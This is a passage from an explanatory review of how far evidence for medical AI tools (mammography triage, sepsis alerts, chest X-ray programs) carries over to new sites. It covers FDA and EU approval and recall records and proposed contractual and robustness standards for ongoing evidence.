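A trial result is evidence about the whole arrangement that the investigators tested. Applying the result at a new site requires judging which parts of that arrangement produced it and whether the new site has them.

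Some countries do not use the standard practice that a trial compared AI against. American screening programmes normally have one reader per mammogram, so they could save readings only by leaving some mammograms unread, which MASAI did not test. Screening intervals also differ between countries. Sweden invites most women every 18 months to two years. A programme with a longer gap would already have more interval cancers, so a 20% increase would mean more additional cancers per 1,000 women.

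For sepsis alerts, even the inputs may differ between hospitals. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to bring TREWScore, a septic-shock score distinct from the TREWS system, to a Dutch hospital. They had difficulty with the patient population, the measurements the score needs and the definition of the outcome. A team that has to change all three is using a different tool from the one the original evidence was about.

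With a new scanner, a triage program could give cancers lower scores, so that only one reader checks them. Suppose that two readers would find 6 cancers per 1,000 women and that a lone reader misses 15% of these. If the program gives 87% of the cancers a score of 10, a lone reader handles the other 0.78 per 1,000 and misses about 0.12. If a different make of scanner lowers that share to 60%, the lone reader handles 2.4 and misses 0.36. If all of these missed cancers, three times as many as before, surfaced before the next screening, they would be enough to use up MASAI's entire margin of 0.35 per 1,000. Another program gave low scores to Swiss mammograms from Philips machines, which shows that such a shift is possible.

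The same question arises when the software is updated. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 was almost identical for the two versions (45.0% and 44.5%). The update therefore seems to improve the scoring of screen-detected cancers, but not of interval cancers, which were MASAI's main outcome.

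Investigators could run a new trial for each version, but the results would come too late. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Trials of accuracy are quicker because the program's result can be checked within days or weeks. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by the manufacturer's employees, reports that AEYE-DS, another autonomous program for retinopathy, has been through three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients in all. Repeated studies can show whether accuracy holds up from one study to the next, but not whether patients keep their sight.

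A trial at many sites would show how much the effect varies between them, as external validation does for accuracy. PRAIM had the necessary variety of machines, but its subgroup analyses covered age, breast density and screening round, not the make of machine. In a stratified trial, investigators would randomize women separately for each make and report each result, but each group would need to be large. If a quarter of MASAI's women had been screened on one make of machine and had shown the same interval cancer ratio of 0.88, the confidence interval would have run from 0.49 to 1.59. That range includes both a halving of interval cancers on that machine and an increase of more than half.

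A cheaper approach is to combine the trial's result with local measurements. After a change of scanner or software, a screening programme can run the old and new versions on stored mammograms with known outcomes and count the cancers that each would assign to only one reader. If the count is no higher with the new version, the main reason to doubt the trial's result is gone, provided that radiologists behave as they did in the trial. To test that assumption, the programme could keep assigning a second reader to a random tenth of the women with low scores. Based on MASAI's figures, this would reduce the saving in readings from 44% to about 40%. It would show within weeks what second readers find that single readers miss.

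## Approval records and proposed standards of evidence

Most medical AI goes on sale without a trial like MASAI. In the United States, companies need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software as a medical device. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* (2026), 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 were authorized through a process called 510(k). A company using this process has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate, but often does not have to test it on patients. The riskiest devices and novel ones with no predicate go through stricter reviews.

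The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device, and several teams have counted what these summaries contain.

### Testing before sale

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, describe their 2021 review of 130 devices that the FDA authorized between 2015 and 2020. Only four of the devices' FDA summaries mentioned a prospective study (one that collected its test data while the device was in use), and none of those four devices was among the 54 the team classed as high-risk. The summaries for 59 devices did not give the number of patients. Among the other 71, the median was 300.

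To see what testing at one site could miss, Wu and colleagues trained three models, each on data from a different American hospital, to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. All three were much less accurate at the other hospitals. On patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the AUROC for white and Black patients differed by 0.024 with the model trained there, and by 0.043 and 0.109 with the other two. They attribute the variation between sites to patient demographics. But the hospitals may also have differed in their machines and labels, as the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study did, and this comparison cannot separate those causes.

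Later reviews cover many more devices.

| | Wu and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 130, authorized 2015 to 2020 | 903, listed by August 2024 | 1,227, listed by July 2025 |
| Prospective testing | 3% | 6% | About 10% |
| Testing at several sites | 28% | – | Rose from 20% to over 50% |
| Results for subgroups of patients | 13% | 16% by sex, 13% by age | – |

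Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found clinical performance studies in the files of 505 devices. Only 12 of these studies were randomized. The files of another 218 devices stated that no such study had been done, and the files of 180 contained no information on whether one had been done.

The evidence for the rise in testing at several sites comes from *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4.1 to read the summaries. When they compared the model's answers with Wu and colleagues' labels, it had correctly identified 90% of the devices tested at several sites but wrongly put 15% of the others in that group. If it made mistakes at those rates throughout, a measured share of 20% would correspond to a true share of about 7%, and 50%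 to about 47%. The increase is therefore probably real, although part of it may reflect companies describing their tests more fully.

Very few approval records can be traced to evidence about patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 devices to registered clinical trials. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, and 25 trials enrolled 500 patients or fewer. Three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

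The figure of three is probably too low. The team found trials through registration numbers in the FDA summaries and searched the medical literature for words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Both searches could miss a trial like MASAI, whose main outcome was interval cancer. The team also did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so the count does not show whether AI devices are worse in this respect.

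### What the public files leave out

A test missing from a summary may still have been done. The summaries Li and colleagues analysed average 11 pages, while a full application often runs to hundreds. Of the 505 performance studies Windecker and colleagues counted, about half had no stated design, and only 183 had a reported sensitivity.

Journal articles sometimes supply information missing from approval records. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), a review of radiology products, found 34 validation studies of one chest X-ray program, Lunit Insight CXR. Of these, 16 gave results for at least one subgroup of patients. That is unusually good coverage, since across all the products only 77 of 545 studies gave both the number of patients in a subgroup and the program's results for them.

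Even a summary that mentions several sites may be of limited use to a hospital elsewhere if it gives only their average result, because calculating a prediction interval requires each site's result.

Some widely used tools have no FDA file. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had no FDA clearance, so no review of approval files could have revealed its weaknesses.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

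AI devices without reported clinical validation are more likely to be recalled, as would be expected if weak testing lets faulty devices onto the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Companies attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also identifies missing information about clinical studies as one of the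 strongest predictors of a recall.

Neither result shows that testing prevents recalls. The FDA's list includes stand-alone programs as well as scanners and monitors that contain some AI, and physical equipment can break. In Windecker and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12% of devices that included hardware and 2% of those that were only software. They had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of devices whose files recorded that there was none. Hardware alone would explain the gap between these last two groups if about 5% of the devices with a study and 57% of those without one included hardware. A split that extreme is unlikely, but a milder one could account for part of the association, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether devices included hardware.

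A recall also requires someone to notice a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. This may be because their products are more widely used, so more people can find faults. Another explanation, suggested by Lee and colleagues, is that investors push these companies to launch too quickly.

Adverse-event reports have a similar limitation. Li and colleagues analysed 1,841 reports about AI devices and found that the most common problem was an incorrect or imprecise result, but many others concerned equipment faults, such as faulty ultrasound probes. In one case, a 78-year-old woman with a suspected stroke vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner. Staff could not see her distress on the camera, and she died. The manufacturer had classed the event as an injury. The report described a serious failure of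 a device on the AI list but did not attribute it to the AI.

A wrong all-clear is much less likely to lead to a report. If a program misses a cancer and the radiologist does too, the clinic may never connect the later diagnosis with the software. Clinically tested devices did go longer before their first report, with a hazard (the rate of first reports at any given time) 57% lower than that of other devices. Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because many events go unreported and report quality varies.

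### What the rules require

US law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but it sets no general minimum accuracy for AI devices in hospitals that took no part in their testing. The FDA's guidance documents describe what it expects in an application. They are not binding, but a company that ignores them risks refusal or delay.

Since 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified updates without a new application. Anthony Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, lists its parts as a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of a chest X-ray program might plan to retrain it for a new make of X-ray machine and promise to release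 the update only if its sensitivity on those images reaches 90%. Extending the program to children might require a new application if the plan did not cover them.

These plans are optional and govern changes to the software. Replacing a hospital's scanner does not trigger a plan if the software stays the same, although a plan can list data drift as a reason for an update.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The comment period closed that December. The request was neither a rule nor draft guidance, and it does not appear to have led to any binding requirement so far.

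The European Union's written requirements go further. Article 15 of its AI Act, which is legally binding, requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" (quoted in Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*). Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy and, under Article 72, monitor performance after sale. The Act gives no error rate or list of tests, and Xian and colleagues consider it too vague to guide developers in particular areas of medicine.

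Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for the high-risk duties, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must still comply with the EU's existing law on medical devices.

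### Promises, evidence and breaches

Because the rules leave so much open, Kelly proposes that developers and hospitals agree on the details themselves. He distinguishes intrinsic trust, which clinicians gain when a system's outputs make sense to them, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that the system works. Extrinsic trust is close to what earlier sections called warranted trust. Kelly treats it as a contract with three promises:

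- **Reliability:** the system's predicted probabilities are well calibrated.
- **Scope and equity:** the developer states whom the system is for, and it performs consistently across groups of those patients.
- **Shift and uncertainty:** the system becomes less confident, or abstains, when its inputs are unfamiliar.

For each promise, a "minimum evidence package" specifies the measurements, who produces and verifies them, and what happens if they get worse. The developer normally produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it. A breach is a material deviation from the performance the hospital accepted at the start.

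Suppose a hospital buys a program that checks emergency chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The developer first supplies a model card, a short document listing the intended patients, the inputs and the known limits. This card covers adults X-rayed on two makes of machine. If the card were incomplete, the hospital would wait for the developer to correct it before using the program.

The hospital then compares the program's predictions with confirmed diagnoses for 2,000 X-rays. A year later, after buying a new machine, it repeats the test on another 2,000. The table shows invented results.

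| Program's rating | Average predicted risk | Collapsed lungs at the start | Collapsed lungs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 45 of 1,500 (3%) |
| Medium | 20% | 66 of 300 (22%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
| High | 80% | 78 of 100 (78%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

One of Kelly's measures for the first promise is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the number of patients in each group. At the start it is

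(1,600 × 0 + 300 × 2 + 100 × 2) / 2,000 = 0.4 percentage points

A year later it is

(1,500 × 2 + 350 × 0 + 150 × 20) / 2,000 = 3.0 percentage points

The error has risen more than sevenfold, so the developer has broken the promise. The agreed responses are to recalibrate or retrain the program, look for the cause, and possibly suspend use.

The example also shows why the wording of the promise matters. Kelly illustrates his framework with PrISM, a prototype that helps to screen patients referred to a Danish online mental health service. Its calibration error of 4.1% counts as good, so the X-ray program would still pass by that standard. The problem appears only when the X-ray program is compared with its own earlier performance. Recalibration could also hide the problem. If the developer relabelled the low-risk group as 3% and the high-risk group as 60%, the calibration error would fall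 to zero, but the same 45 patients with collapsed lungs would still receive a low rating. Kelly's package also includes sensitivity, which would have fallen from 90% to 78% if the hospital counts medium and high ratings as flags. For a hospital that wants to stop checking all-clears, the most useful promise would be a limit on the share of all-clears that are wrong. That share has tripled in this example.

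The second promise is harder to test. Suppose 20 of the patients with collapsed lungs had their X-rays taken on portable machines, and the program found 17 of them. Its sensitivity for this group is 85%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 97%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the program does worse on portable X-rays. Kelly acknowledges that small subgroups limit what hospitals can analyse. If the result were clearly bad, one of his remedies would be to exclude the group from the model card. This would protect those patients from the program's errors but also deny them any benefit.

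For the third promise, the hospital sets a limit on uncertainty so that the program withholds its answer on about 5% of X-rays at the start. If the new machine raises that share to 12%, the hospital has an early warning, but the limit does not detect the confident errors described earlier.

A program cannot use negative log-likelihood, one of the uncertainty measures Kelly suggests, to decide whether to abstain on a new patient, because calculating it requires knowing the true diagnosis. Negative log-likelihood is −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to that diagnosis. It is 0.22 if p was 80% and 3.0 if p was 5%. The program could instead use predictive entropy, another of Kelly's measures, which depends only on the probabilities the program assigns to the possible answers.

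Kelly calls for new evidence every year and whenever the program is updated or the patients change, but not when a hospital gets a new X-ray machine. In the example, clinicians could therefore have relied on the program for most of a year after its errors became more common. A hospital could solve this by having the agreement also require new evidence after an equipment change.

Kelly's contract is not a legal one and does not settle who is liable for harm. A hospital that wanted to enforce the promises would have to put them in its purchase agreement. Writing about English negligence law, Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, however accurate an AI tool is on average, doctors should have a duty to use or follow it only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge when it applies. She adds that if a company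 or hospital fails to keep or disclose records within its control, courts may draw conclusions against it. That would give companies and hospitals a reason to collect the evidence that Kelly asks for.

### Choosing the tests

Kelly's framework covers what should happen when performance falls, but not which changes a developer should test for in advance. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31% had no robustness assessment. For a third, the only evidence of robustness was consistent results across several datasets, which is weak evidence if nobody knows how the datasets differ. About 10% had results from outside institutions.

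Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the realistic changes most likely to cause trouble in practice. Computer scientists often test robustness instead by altering an image within a fixed mathematical distance, but the altered images may not resemble anything a clinic would produce. The sample specification for a program that drafts MRI reports includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults, cropped images, typing errors in the instructions and images that are not MRI scans. The program may refuse to answer if the image quality is too poor.

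A similar list for the collapsed-lung program might include portable machines, rotated patients and chest tubes. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a model could use them as a shortcut. Each item would become one or more tests. Xian and colleagues' examples include no pass marks, so a developer could test everything on the list and still sell a program that did badly. The specification is therefore more useful with a contract like Kelly's, which would set the required result and the consequence of missing it.

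Reporting guidelines list what investigators should disclose, including failures and the origin of the data, but do not set how good the results must be. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of clinical trials of AI, CONSORT-AI covers their results, and CLAIM covers studies of AI in medical imaging. All three are voluntary. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in heart arteries, reports an average compliance of 63% with CLAIM. Journals could raise compliance by refusing papers that leave items out.

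### The cost of more evidence

Under current arrangements, a company that pays for evidence may gain little from it. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe start-ups whose investors reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers that pay for cleared devices whether or not patients do better. Running a trial across many hospitals also means working with different record systems and training staff at each site.

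Delaying a good tool can also harm patients. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of preventing 10 deaths a year and a 20% chance of causing 15. It will be obsolete in four years, and a test would show for certain whether it works.

| Policy | Expected deaths prevented over four years |
|---|---|
| Use it everywhere without a test | 20 |
| Test it for one year, then use it if it works | 24 |
| Test it for three years, then use it if it works | 8 |
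| Use it in half of hospitals during a one-year test, then everywhere if it works | 26.5 |

In this example, a short test is worth the delay, but a long one does more harm than no test. The best policy is staged adoption, in which some hospitals use the tool while the others serve as a comparison. It is best only if the tool is more likely to help than to harm. If the tool's chance of working were 50%, using it in half of hospitals before the results were known would lead to more deaths on average than waiting.

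Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staging the evidence as well. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied stored data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients, and afterwards a trial of at least 2,000 that measures outcomes that matter to patients. Lee and colleagues suggest that some clearances could expire unless the company supplies confirming data, which would give the company a reason to finish the later stages.

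A single minimum of 2,000 patients would not suit every tool. At the rates seen in MASAI, a trial of 2,000 women would record about three interval cancers, far too few to compare two ways of screening. Death among patients with sepsis is a more common outcome, and a trial of 2,000 patients would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16% to 11.5%, but few sepsis alerts are likely to reduce mortality that much.

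Small hospitals have a different difficulty, because a local test takes about the same amount of work however many patients benefit from it. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on each of 900 X-rays to establish the correct diagnoses, the work takes 90 hours in total. That is about three seconds per X-ray for a hospital that takes 100,000 a year, but 65 seconds for one that takes 5,000, which could use up most of the time the program saves. A rule that every hospital must run its own full test each year could therefore leave small hospitals without tools that larger ones use.

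*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by Nigam Shah and colleagues, proposed laboratories that would evaluate AI models for many health systems, so a small hospital could use results it could not afford to produce. But a laboratory's patients and machines may differ from the hospital's own, so its report would still be an external validation rather than a local one.

Small hospitals could also pool their cases. If ten of them each contributed 90 X-rays, each would need only nine hours of radiologists' time. But the combined result could hide a problem at one hospital. If the program was wrong about 2% of X-rays at nine hospitals and 12% at the tenth, the overall error rate would be only 3%. Separate results for each hospital would probably reveal the difference even with so few cases, since there would be about 11 errors on average at the tenth and about two at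 each of the others. A shared service would therefore have to report each hospital's errors separately and follow up with a larger sample wherever the count looked high.
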